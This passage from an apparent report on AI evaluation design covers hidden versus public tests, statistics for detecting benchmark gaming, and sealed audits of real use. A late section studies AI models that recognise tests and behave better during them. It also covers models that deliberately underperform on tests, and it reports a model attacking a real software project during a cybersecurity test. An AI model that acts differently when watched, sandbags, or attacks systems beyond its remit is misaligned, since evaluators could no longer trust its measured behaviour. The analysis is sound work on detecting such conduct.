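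The figures also suggest that a hidden test of the same five visible classes could have solved only part of the problem. If all ten classes count equally in the full test, the gaming model's accuracy on the visible classes was about 91.4% on the test pictures, almost 6 points below its visible score. In the honest run, the difference was only about 1 point. The hidden test could have exposed the gaming model's inflated score. But it would still have rewarded neglecting the other five classes, because the model really had improved on the visible ones, from about 85.6% to 91.4% on the test pictures.

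In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues extended the visible metric to the neglected classes without changing what the evaluator hid. This reduced the effect of gaming but didn't eliminate it. An evaluator who notices that a score leaves out something important may gain more by adding it to the public test than by giving the hidden tests more weight.

The decline on the neglected classes is too large to be due to the choice of test pictures. The test had about 5,000 pictures of these classes, so the difference between the two runs has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Retraining the model could also change the result, and Kim and colleagues report no intervals for that variation. But they did repeat the experiment with other seeds, other choices of neglected classes, and 20% and 40% of participants gaming. The pattern was the same each time, and the harm grew with the share of participants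 gaming.

### When the hidden test measures a different mix of skills

Kim and colleagues assume in their simulation that the hidden result follows true performance. Dave and colleagues simulate a market that shows what can happen when this assumption fails without any leak or cheating. In this market, six companies develop AI models over 40 rounds. Each model has a level of ability in six skills: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks independently). A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, and the researchers set the weights for each of 13 benchmarks.

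They compared five designs:

- **All public.** Every benchmark uses its public skill weights.
- **Mixed.** Eight benchmarks are public, three are partly private and two are fully private, roughly as in the real market of 2024–2025.
- **Mostly private.** Private tests dominate, and their skill weights differ slightly from the public ones.
- **All private.** Every benchmark uses only hidden tests, with skill weights that differ more.
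- **Control.** Reporting is private, but the skill weights are the same as in the public design.

In runs where language models made the companies' decisions, the gap between score and user satisfaction was smaller under the all-private design than under the all-public design on ten benchmarks and larger on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. In runs with fixed decision rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and widened on the same three plus Adversarial Robustness, where the change was slight. The three large increases were consistent, appearing in all 10 runs with language models and in at least 96% of the 50 runs with fixed rules.

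The cause was the change in skill weights. User satisfaction depends on what a model can do and what its users need, so scoring the model differently doesn't affect it. The score changes by

Σ ability in a skill × (hidden skill weight − public skill weight)

The earlier clinical example follows this formula. Knowledge has a public skill weight of 65% in Clinical Reasoning, but across all 13 benchmarks reasoning has more total weight than knowledge (about 26% compared with 16%). The simulated companies therefore invested more in reasoning, and their scores rose when the hidden version gave reasoning more credit. On most other benchmarks, the hidden version moved credit away from a skill the companies were strong in, so scores fell towards the level of satisfaction.

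Dave and colleagues describe the change in skill weights with a cosine, which measures how similar two lists of weights are and equals 1 when their proportions are the same. The all-private design aims for 0.85, which can be a large change. For example, a cosine of 0.85 could turn a benchmark that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning into one that is 37% knowledge and 63% reasoning. The score of a model with abilities of 60 in knowledge and 80 in reasoning would then rise from 67 to about 73. With six skills, each weight can change less, but the test would still measure something noticeably different.

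Dave and colleagues based the size of the change partly on correlations between real benchmarks and partly on the TruthfulQA retro-holdout. The retro-holdout is a loose comparison, because Haimes and colleagues matched their hidden questions to the public ones as closely as possible. The lower scores they found are therefore evidence that the public results were inflated, not that the hidden test measures different skills. The simulation uses a single parameter for contamination, practice for a type of test and deliberate differences in design, so it can't show which matters most.

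The control design shows how much the result depends on this parameter. When the hidden tests kept the public skill weights, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance. Secrecy alone therefore had no consistent effect in this market. This is weak evidence about real secrecy, however, because the simulated companies had no test items to memorise. On the ten benchmarks where the gap shrank, the new scoring caused almost all of the shrinking, so those results are not evidence that hiding tests discourages gaming.

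Other choices by the researchers affect which benchmarks get worse. When they included a test of specialist knowledge among the initial benchmarks, the gaps on Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules, though the gap on Instruction Following still did. When they measured satisfaction only among users who care most about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks changed from shrinking to widening or the reverse. Ten out of 13 therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of the proportion among real benchmarks.

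The general point still holds with these changes. In the formula for the gap, b is the difference between the hidden result and true performance, whatever causes it. A hidden test that gives too much credit to a skill developers already have will overstate their models' performance, and giving the hidden test more weight makes this worse. This error is also hard to foresee when designing the test. Dave and colleagues found that predictions based on the companies' initial abilities got the direction of change wrong for three benchmarks, because the companies' investments in the following rounds shaped their strengths.

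### Choosing the ratio

For an evaluator who only wants the most accurate score, and whose hidden test is sound, there is a formula for the best hidden weight. A score can be wrong because the public result is inflated or because the sample of questions was lucky or unlucky. More hidden weight reduces the first kind of error, but it can increase the second if there are few hidden items. Let g be the inflation of the public result, and let v_pub and v_hid be the squares of the two standard errors. The hidden weight with the smallest expected squared error is

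h* = (g² + v_pub) / (g² + v_pub + v_hid)

With 800 public and 200 hidden items, and a model that is right about 80% of the time, the standard errors are about 1.4 and 2.8 points. The best hidden weight then depends heavily on the inflation:

| Inflation of the public result (points) | Best hidden weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 93% |

If nobody games the test, every item should count equally, so hidden items should get 20% of the weight, the same as their share of the budget. With 5 points of inflation, the typical error is 2.5 points at the best weight and 2.8 points with only hidden items, but 4.2 points if all items count equally. Any hidden weight from 60% to 100% does almost as well as the best one, so an evaluator who suspects serious inflation can justify giving hidden items more than 20% of the weight without knowing the inflation precisely.

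The figures change with the number of hidden items, because having more items makes the hidden result less noisy. They also change if developers respond to the new weight. In the example with gaming costs, a hidden weight of 50% cuts the inflation from 5 points to 2.5, and a smaller weight would be enough for the inflation that remains. But if the evaluator then lowered the weight, gaming would become worthwhile again. The evaluator should therefore choose the weight based on how much gaming would remain under it, rather than how much there was under the old rules.

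Inflation also differs between developers, but the evaluator has to use the same weight for all of them. To produce a ranking, the evaluator needs to remove only the differences in inflation. If every public result is inflated by 5 points, the public ranking is already correct apart from noise, and giving more weight to a few hidden items could make it less reliable. In the same situation, a regulator with a fixed pass mark would need to give the hidden items more weight, because it has to remove the inflation itself.

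None of this helps if the hidden result is as inflated as the public one, or if the hidden test measures the wrong skills. The evaluator then needs a better hidden test before deciding how much it should count. The formula also leaves out participation and the value of public results to developers who use them to improve their models. Kim and colleagues suggest a small public weight for consortia whose members don't trust each other and where privacy rules restrict direct audits. For voluntary community projects, where people may leave if the process seems unfair, they put more emphasis on openness about how the evaluation works. They don't recommend one ratio for every setting, and their simulation provides no basis for one, because it fixes how strongly participants react to lower rewards and doesn't include the possibility that those who game the evaluation will stop. An operator could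 estimate how strongly participants react by changing the weight in small steps and recording who leaves, and could estimate how many stop gaming by auditing some participants before and after each change.

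## How many hidden tests does it take to detect gaming without accusing honest participants?

An evaluator can give inflated public results less weight without knowing who inflated them. Accusing a developer requires evidence about that developer, and the simplest evidence is a hidden score well below the public one. But honest developers sometimes show the same shortfall by chance. How often the evaluator detects gaming, and how often it accuses honest developers, depend on how many tests it runs and how many of them are hidden.

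### Comparing the two scores

Suppose an evaluator runs N tests with a hidden budget share of s. (The hidden weight doesn't matter here, because the evaluator compares the two results before combining them.) The hidden score then rests on sN items and the public score on the other (1 − s)N. If a model answers a share p of the items correctly, the squared standard errors of the two scores are p(1 − p)/(sN) and p(1 − p)/((1 − s)N). For independent scores these squares add up, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of

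SE = √( p(1 − p)/N × (1/s + 1/(1 − s)) )

The sum in the inner brackets is smallest when s is one half, because a score based on few items is noisy, whether those items are hidden or public.

A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in a given direction 5% of the time. An evaluator who accepts a false positive rate of 5% therefore flags a developer whose hidden score is more than 1.645 standard errors below the public one. In the running example, with 1,000 items, a true performance of 80% and public results inflated by 5 points, this gives:

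| Hidden budget share | Standard error of the difference (points) | Shortfall that triggers a flag (points) | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8 | 9.5 | 22% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 32% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 5.2 | 47% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 4.5 | 57% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 63% |

The figures are symmetric around 50%, so hiding 90% of the items gives the same 32% power as hiding 10%. Power changes little near the middle. An evaluator who can hide only 30% of the items loses 6 points of power compared with hiding half, while hiding only 10% cuts power in half.

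Even with the best split, the evaluator misses more than a third of developers who inflate their results by 5 points. To catch 80% of them with an equal split, it needs

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 4p(1 − p) / gap²

where 0.842 is the extra margin, in standard errors, that 80% power requires. Because the gap is squared, detecting half the inflation takes four times as many tests:

| Inflation (points) | Total tests, half of them hidden | Hidden tests, if the public score is already known precisely |
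|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 2.5 | 6,300 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The last column applies if the evaluator already has a precise public score, for instance from a benchmark with tens of thousands of questions. More public tests would then add almost nothing, so every new test should be hidden. Most public benchmarks are smaller. With 1,000 public items, catching 5 points of inflation with 80% power takes about 650 hidden items instead of 400. With 2.5 points of inflation, no number of hidden items can reach 80% power, because the noise in the public score alone keeps the power below about 63%.

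Many hidden tests are far too small to detect gaming reliably without accusing honest participants. At scores around 75%, comparing the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2, which have 120 tasks each, would detect score inflation of 5 percentage points only about 23% of the time.

The calculations also assume that items are independent, but tasks from the same software project are not. If 1,000 tasks come from 50 projects, with 20 tasks each, and results within a project have a correlation of only 0.1, the tasks carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. An evaluator who needs more power should therefore add new projects before adding more tasks from existing ones.

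### What the mix ratio does in theory

In the first version of their federated learning paper, Kim and colleagues derive a similar formula for their challenge mix ratio, π, the probability that a round includes a hidden challenge. The number of rounds needed to detect a manipulation is proportional to 1/Δ², where

Δ² = evidence from ordinary metrics + π × η² × (change in true performance)² / σ²

Here η measures how strongly the challenge score responds to true performance, and σ² is the variance of that score. The evidence from challenges is proportional to π. If the ordinary metrics provide no evidence of a manipulation, raising π from 10% to 20% halves the number of rounds needed to detect it.

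However, the challenge term is zero if the manipulation leaves true performance unchanged, as in the running example. The gaming developer's hidden score of 80% is suspicious only when compared with a public score of 85%. The formula misses this because Kim and colleagues assume that the evaluator already knows what an honest participant's ordinary metrics would be. Real evaluators rarely know that, and the hidden score is useful partly because it gives them an estimate. The theorem therefore understates how much challenges contribute to detection.

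By contrast, an appendix to the same version advises operators to use no more challenges than necessary, because its formula multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − π)², which is about 1.6 at a mix ratio of 20% and 4 at 50%. The theorem is about whether a participant has manipulated anything, while the appendix is about estimating whether the system's Manipulability Index is below a tolerated level. The appendix also assumes that mixing in challenges shrinks the effect the operator is trying to measure. An evaluator can avoid this dilution by recording public and hidden results separately, and can still combine them afterwards for the final score.

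Neither formula has much experimental support. Kim and colleagues list detection power and false positive rate among their measures, but they report no values for either in the text. Under the experiment heading "Power Curves", they discuss the Manipulability Index and the Price of Gaming instead.

### Why most flagged developers may be innocent

Even with a false positive rate of 5%, most of the developers a test flags can be honest. Suppose 1,000 developers take the test and 50 of them are gaming it. A test with 63% power flags about 32 of the 50. It also flags 5% of the 950 honest developers, or about 48. Only about 40% of the 80 flagged developers are gaming the test.

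The share of flagged developers who are guilty depends heavily on how common gaming is. If 30% of developers game, the same test gives a share of about 84%. A stricter threshold also raises the share. At a false positive rate of 1%, and with 5% of developers gaming, about 66% of those flagged are guilty, but the proportion of gaming developers the test catches falls to 36%. The evaluator usually doesn't know how many developers are gaming, so it can't tell from the flags alone how many of its accusations are wrong.

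Unequal difficulty can do more damage. If the hidden items are 3 points harder than the public ones, every honest developer is expected to score 3 points lower on them. In the running example with an equal split, the evaluator then flags about 32% of honest developers instead of 5%. The test also appears to work better, because it now catches about 94% of the developers who game it. But if 5% of developers game the test, only about 13% of those flagged have done so.

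Adding items makes this problem worse. With 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the evaluator measures the 3-point difference so precisely that about 98% of honest developers are flagged. If the hidden items are 3 points easier, honest developers are safe, but the chance of detecting gaming with 1,000 items falls to about 20%.

Chance differences in difficulty also matter if all developers answer the same items. If the evaluator splits one pool at random and the harder items happen to land in the hidden half, many honest developers will fall short together. The 5% is an average over all possible splits, so one edition of a test might produce hardly any false accusations and the next dozens.

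There is little evidence on how often such systems accuse honest participants in practice. In the revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues checked whether an operator who audits only some participants can estimate the risk of gaming well enough to know when to act. They tested six profiles of behaviour with 10%, 25% and 50% of participants audited, and found one false positive among the six at each audit rate.

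One false positive in six profiles is a rate of 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 64%. If some of the six profiles did warrant action, the false-positive rate is higher than 17%, because only the others could produce a false positive. With six profiles, the measured rate can change only in steps of 17 points, so a fall from 17% to 10% would probably go unnoticed. The results therefore don't show that auditing more participants fails to help. The three audit levels also don't amount to 18 separate tests if the same profile caused the error each time.

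### Matched items, reference systems and second tests

The best way to make public and hidden items equally difficult is to write them all together and choose at random which ones to publish. Any remaining difference in difficulty is then due to chance. If a benchmark is already public, the evaluator has to write new items and check them against the old ones, as Haimes and colleagues did for TruthfulQA.

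Matching items in pairs can also increase power. A program might make a hidden twin of each public task by redrawing its numbers. An honest participant's model tends to pass both or fail both, so comparing the two results cancels much of the noise. If results on twins have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with 500 pairs falls from 2.5 to 1.8 percentage points, and the power in the running example rises from 63% to about 87%. The twins must differ enough that memorising the public task doesn't also solve the hidden one, or the comparison would miss the gaming.

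If the evaluator can't match the items well enough, it can measure the difference in difficulty using systems it knows were not gamed. These might be models from before the public test existed, or ones the evaluator trained itself. If they score an average of 3 points lower on the hidden set than on the public one, the evaluator subtracts 3 points from every other developer's shortfall. This also corrects for a split that by chance made one set harder for every system.

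The reference scores are noisy too. If their errors are independent of the tested model's, subtracting the result of a single reference system reduces the power from 63% to about 40%. With ten reference systems, the power is about 59%. The loss is smaller if the same items are hard for both the reference systems and the tested model, because part of the noise cancels out. The reference systems also need to be about as capable as the tested model, since a difference in difficulty may not show up in the scores of weak models.

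Requiring a second test before any penalty removes most accusations that arise from chance. In the example with 1,000 developers, the first test flags about 79, including 48 who are honest. If these 79 take another test with 4,000 new items, half of them hidden, it flags about 31 of the 32 gaming developers again, but only two or three of the honest ones. About 93% of the developers flagged twice are therefore gaming the test.

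The second test adds an average of only about 316 items per developer, because most developers never take it. Giving every developer a single test of 1,316 items, with the same overall false positive rate of 0.25%, would catch about 29% of those gaming, compared with about 62% for the two-stage design. The two-stage design can't catch more than the 63% caught by the first test, because developers who pass that test aren't retested.

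For this to work, the second test needs new public items as well as new hidden ones. If an honest developer was lucky on the 500 public items and the evaluator compares that same score with 500 new hidden items, the luck counts against the developer again. The chance of flagging an honest developer twice is then about 1.2%, almost five times as high as with a completely new test. A second test also doesn't help if both hidden sets are too hard for the same reason, for example because the same people wrote them in the same style.

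Kim and colleagues recommend that operators impose severe penalties only when several signals agree. They also recommend giving the accused the evidence and the threshold, and having someone independent reassess the case on appeal. Agreement is convincing only if the signals can fail separately. If a participant scores low on a hidden set, signs of test questions in the training data are a second piece of evidence, but a low rank on the same set is not.

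### When one violation is enough

Some gaming shows up as rare violations instead of a lower average. A model trained to follow a safety rule in every known test might still break it in 1% of unfamiliar situations. The public score would show no problem, and a 1% difference is too small to detect by comparing averages. The evaluator should instead count violations in hidden challenges.

If the model breaks the rule with probability q in each challenge, and the m challenges are independent, the chance of seeing at least one violation is

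1 − (1 − q)^m

For q = 1%, the chance of detecting gaming is about 63% with 100 challenges and 95% with 299. For q = 0.1%, it takes 2,995 challenges to reach 95%. The public tests provide no information here, so an equal split between public and hidden tests is no longer best, and the whole budget should go to hidden challenges.

Improving the challenges can help more than adding new ones. If the evaluator finds situations in which the model breaks the rule 10% of the time, 29 challenges give a 95% chance of seeing a violation. A violation would show that the model can break the rule, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

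Finding no violations puts an upper limit on how often they occur but can't prove that there are none. After 300 challenges without a violation, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the violation rate in such challenges is below about 1%. The same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 challenges without a violation.

One confirmed violation would be enough to identify a model that breaks the rule if honest models never did, but honest models occasionally make mistakes, and so do the programs or people that grade them. Suppose an honest model appears to break the rule in 0.1% of challenges. In a test of 300, about 26% of honest models would have at least one apparent violation. If the evaluator requires two, this falls to about 4%, but the chance of catching a model that actually breaks the rule in 1% of challenges falls from 95% to 80%. Checking each apparent violation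 by hand may be better than requiring a second one, as there will usually be only a few.

### Testing the same participants again and again

If an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of falsely accusing an honest developer in each test, and runs 12 independent tests a year, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the risk for the whole year at or below 5% by dividing that 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 12 tests may have a false positive rate of only about 0.4%.

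In the running example, the correction cuts the power of each test from 63% to about 25%. If a developer games all year, the chance that at least one of the 12 tests detects it is still about 97%. The main drawback is slower detection, which takes an average of about four tests instead of between one and two. This assumes new items for every test.

The correction reduces power more when an evaluator applies it across developers. If the evaluator tests 100 developers once each and wants at most a 5% chance of falsely accusing anyone, each test can have a false positive rate of at most 0.05%. Power then falls to about 9%, and there are no later rounds to catch gaming that the test misses. If a flag leads only to a second test, it makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of innocent developers among those flagged.

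Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, study repeated checks in a simulation based on European rules for online platforms. A company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of the rounds against the true value. The auditor flags a report if the difference exceeds

tolerance + z × √( reported value × (1 − reported value) / number of cases )

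Here the tolerance is a fixed allowance, and z is 1.96 without a correction. One of the simulated auditors checks four rounds, so the Bonferroni correction raises its z to about 2.5. Burnat and Davidson tested the check with and without the correction on honest reports with random noise. They found that the correction controls the risk of a false accusation across all the checks, but delays detection of companies whose misreporting varies from round to round.

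The formula shows how the correction can make variable misreporting harder to catch without affecting the detection of steady misreporting. With 1,000 cases, a true value near 50% and no tolerance, the auditor flags differences above 3.1 points without the correction and above about 4 points with it. A simulated company that always adds 5 points exceeds both limits, so the first check catches it either way. Another calculates its figure in five slightly different ways each round and reports the highest, which adds between 4 and 5 points on average but sometimes much less. By the same formula, the correction reduces the chance that a check catches this company from about 71% to 59%.

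A company can also avoid detection by reporting fewer cases. In one simulated strategy, the company cuts its reported cases from 1,000 to 100 when its results are poor. The auditor's limit then widens from 3.1 to 9.8 points, and a 5-point exaggeration passes. Burnat and Davidson propose flagging any report with fewer than 500 cases. But with 500 cases, the limit corrected for repeated checks is about 5.6 points, so the same exaggeration would still pass. An evaluator who uses this correction therefore has to raise the minimum sample too.

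These simulated checks are easier than real ones because the auditor knows the true value exactly. A real auditor would have to estimate it from hidden tests, which adds the noise described above.

### Stopping early without cheating

Evaluators can save hidden items by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, but checking an ordinary test repeatedly as results come in increases false accusations. An evaluator who uses the 1.96 limit and checks the accumulated results five times, at equal intervals, flags about 14% of honest participants instead of 5%. With ten checks, the rate is about 19%.

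A sequential test updates the evidence after each challenge. Suppose honest models appear to break a rule in 0.1% of challenges, and the evaluator wants to detect models that break it in 1%. The evaluator starts with a score of 1. After each challenge, they multiply the score by the probability of the result for a gaming model divided by its probability for an honest one. A violation multiplies the score by 10, and a challenge without one multiplies it by about 0.991. The evaluator accuses the developer if the score reaches 20.

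One violation is never enough to accuse a model, but two are enough if they occur within the first 179 challenges, and three if they occur within the first 435. For an honest model, the expected total stays at 1 however long the test runs, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check after every challenge and stop at any time, and the false positive rate will still be at most 5%. This guarantee requires the assumed violation rate for honest models to be correct. If they actually break the rule in 0.3% of challenges, the evaluator will accuse more of them.

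*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses the same kind of test in the other direction, to certify that a system's rate of harmful events is not too high. (Inderjeet Singh, of Fujitsu Research of Europe, is not the first author of the Chatbot Arena study.) The systems include cooperating simulated robots and an AI agent that handles banking tasks. The evaluator sets a reference rate of harmful events and a higher rate to rule out. Each trial without a harmful event strengthens the evidence that the system's rate is below the higher one, and each harmful event weakens that evidence.

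In one example, the reference rate is 22.5%, the rate to rule out is 88%, and the evidence total must reach 160 for a certificate. Each trial without an event multiplies the total by about 6.5, so a system with no events in its first three trials gets a certificate. If an event occurs in one of those three, the system needs at least five trials. A system whose event rate stays at 88% or more has at most a 1 in 160 chance of ever getting a certificate.

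This test is fast because it rules out only large differences. With no limit on trials, even a system with an event rate of 50% would almost certainly get the certificate eventually. Ruling out smaller differences takes many more trials. Singh calculates that, with a reference rate of 45%, ruling out an excess of 1 percentage point would take about 22,942 trials on average, compared with a budget of 40. By the same formula, ruling out an excess of 10 points would take at least 230. A budget of 40 is enough to rule out only an excess of about 23 points or more.

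If the testing budget runs out before the evidence reaches the limit, Singh classes the assessment as unresolved. This third outcome protects honest participants, because a system can go uncertified without having been shown to break the rules. Treating every unresolved case as a failure would punish developers for the evaluator's small budget.

Some trials also use up budget without producing a result, for example when a simulated robot never issues a plan. If only 20 of 40 planned challenges are usable and none shows a violation, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 14%, compared with about 7% if all 40 had been usable. Singh warns that an attacker's interference can affect which trials produce a result, so conclusions from the usable trials may not apply to the rest. An evaluator should therefore record how often each participant's challenges produce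 no result, and investigate if this happens to one participant far more often than to the others.

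## What if the tested party recognises the test or learns its content?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that a system fails on tests as often as it fails on the same tasks in ordinary use. A system that can recognise a test may be more careful during it, even if it has never seen the questions. Secrecy can also fail completely if a task description reveals the hidden test or the tested party obtains the grading program.

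### A bias that more tests do not remove

Suppose a system fails in a share p of ordinary cases. It recognises a share d of the tests, and on those it fails less often, by a fraction e. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, shows that the measured failure rate is then

p × (1 − d × e)

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 10%, it recognises half the tests, and recognition cuts its failures by 80%. It then fails 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does, so the evaluator measures a 6% failure rate.

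Running more tests of the same kind only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. With 100 tests, the 95% confidence interval around a measured 6% runs from about 1% to 11%, which still includes the true rate. With 10,000 tests, it narrows to between 5.5% and 6.5%, which excludes the true rate.

deVadoss calculates how often this lets a bad system pass. The evaluator runs 400 tests and certifies a system only if the results show, with 97.5% confidence, that it fails in less than 5% of cases. In practice that means at most 11 failures. The systems in the table all fail too often to deserve a certificate, and recognising a test cuts their failures by 60%:

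| True failure rate | Chance of passing if it recognises no tests | Half the tests | All the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

A longer test can make this problem worse. The system in the top right corner has a measured failure rate of 2.4%, well below the limit, so it misses a certificate only through bad luck. With 1,600 tests, such bad luck is less likely, and the system would pass more than 99% of the time.

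An evaluator who knew d and e could correct the result by dividing it by 1 − de. But if de could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, a measured rate of 6% could mean a true rate of 7.5% or of 15%. The sign of e can also be uncertain, because a model that deliberately underperforms on tests it recognises has a negative e. The test then overstates the model's failures and could make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is.

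Comparing public and hidden scores can miss this bias, so the evaluator needs to know how the system behaves when it isn't being tested. The best-documented case of someone discovering this involves cars.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016. The software detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the US Department of Justice, those responsible chose to cheat when they realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that met the stricter US limits and still attracted enough customers.

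The formula for failure rates also works for quantities of pollution. A car that emits 40 times the limit on the road and exactly the limit in the laboratory has an e of 97.5%, and a d of 1 if it recognises every test. Volkswagen's software could recognise the test because the official procedure was standardised. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software's inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". Repeating that procedure on more cars would have produced more clean results.

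Road measurements exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and that two of the three were also tested in the California regulator's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

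These figures did not prove cheating, because ordinary driving can be harder on an engine than a laboratory test, much as new questions can be harder than old ones. European researchers already knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) dates the European Commission's measurements of the problem to 2012 and attributes it to weaknesses in both the test procedures and their enforcement. The proof against Volkswagen came from further investigation. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the two agencies demanded an explanation for the road results, and Volkswagen then admitted to the software in September 2015. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

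### How the emissions tests changed

The American response resembles a randomised challenge. A week after the first violation notice, Bunker (2015) warned car manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, that the agency might supplement the standard tests by testing any vehicle under conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. Bunker did not specify the conditions, but acknowledged that the extra tests could delay approval and add mileage to test cars.

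Before the emissions scandal broke, European officials had compared two ways of making the test harder to recognise, random driving patterns in the laboratory and measurements on the road. *A complementary emissions test for light-duty vehicles* (Weiss, Bonnel and colleagues, 2013) found both technically feasible. Random patterns could use existing laboratories and expertise, but road tests covered a wider range of conditions and might be better at preventing cars from detecting the test. However, road tests raised unresolved safety questions, portable equipment was scarce, and the tests depended on weather, season and geography. AI evaluators have a similar choice between varying the questions in an artificial test and measuring real use, which is less convenient but makes it harder for the system to recognise that it is being tested.

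The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) required cars to meet binding limits in road tests, at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers also had to give the authorities a confidential description of any strategy that changes the emissions controls under particular conditions. The regulation also protects honest manufacturers by excluding extreme driving intended to make a car pass or fail. New models have had to pass the road test since September 2017, and a 2018 regulation added checks on cars already in use, including checks for cheating software.

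The Joint Research Centre has since tested about 90 cars approved under the new rules, and all of them met the nitrogen oxide limits for road tests. Most of the older diesel cars it measured emitted far more than their laboratory limits. This is good evidence that cars became cleaner, but the centre tested under the conditions set in the regulation, so the results are weaker evidence about driving outside those conditions. The road limits were also higher than the laboratory limit, though Europe has gradually reduced them from 2.1 times that limit to 1.1 times.

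### AI models that say they are being tested

Gal (2024) uses the Volkswagen case in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* to argue that evaluators should always assume an adversarial setting. The analogy is imperfect, because Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, whereas a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

AI models now often mention that they might be in a test. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described how Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July. When the institute gave newer Claude models the same scenario, they attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported a similar trend, with more signs than before that the model knew about evaluations.

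The institute's result has two possible explanations. If a model's measured failure rate falls from 10% to 6%, its true rate may have fallen to 6%, or it may still be 10% while the product de has risen from 0 to 0.4. Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and one that also suspects a test in ordinary conversations may behave well there too. The institute found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, which is one sign that the model was not simply treating the scenario as unreal.

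An evaluator could try to make tests more realistic until models stop recognising them. This lowers d, but the evaluator can't be sure by how much, and a more capable model may notice differences that the last one missed.

### The sealed audit

deVadoss proposes to stop building separate tests and examine a secret sample of real use. Suppose a company expects its AI system to handle 100,000 cases next month:

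1. Before the month starts, an auditor draws 400 case numbers at random and keeps them secret.
2. The auditor publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the list and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the auditor can't later produce a different list that matches it.
3. The system handles all 100,000 cases as usual.
4. Afterwards, an independent person or program judges the 400 chosen cases. The auditor publishes the list and the random number, so that anyone can check them against the code.

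When the system handles a case, it can't tell whether the case is in the sample. It may know that an audit is taking place, but it can't behave better only on the audited cases. The failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use. In the earlier example with a true failure rate of 10%, the auditor would find about 40 failures in 400 cases, compared with about 24 in recognisable tests. The chance of certifying a system that fails too often stays below the chosen 2.5%, however good the system is at recognising tests. For the system with a true failure rate of 6%, that chance is 0.2%.

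The commitment protects the company as well, because it prevents an auditor from replacing the chosen cases after seeing the results, whether to harm the company or to favour it.

The same 400 cases can be used to grade evaluators. If an evaluator predicted a failure rate of r, a standard penalty based on squared errors has an expected value of

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

which is lowest when r equals the true rate, p. If the penalty used recognisable tests instead, the evaluator in the example would do best by predicting 6%, even if they knew that the true rate was 10%.

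### What a sealed audit requires

The guarantee holds only if the list stays secret and the system cannot detect which cases someone is preparing to judge. The judge must be independent, because a company that controls the judging can hide failures. It must also be possible to tell afterwards whether a case was a failure. deVadoss calls keeping the judging invisible and being able to identify failures "costs, not obstacles". That seems fair for a program that either runs or crashes, but it is optimistic for medical or legal advice whose consequences take months to appear.

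An audit needs many cases to protect small groups of users. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its users, and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases would include about four from that group, and the system would have about an 85% chance of being certified. To give the group its own reliable guarantee, an auditor who samples from all users in proportion would need about 31,200 cases.

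Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If one case in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, a random sample of 400 cases has a 0.4% chance of including one. Challenges aimed at that failure would be more likely to find it, if the system doesn't recognise them. The audit also needs real users, so it comes too late to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Sealed audits are a good way to check the rate of fairly common failures after release, but they can't replace hidden tests before release.

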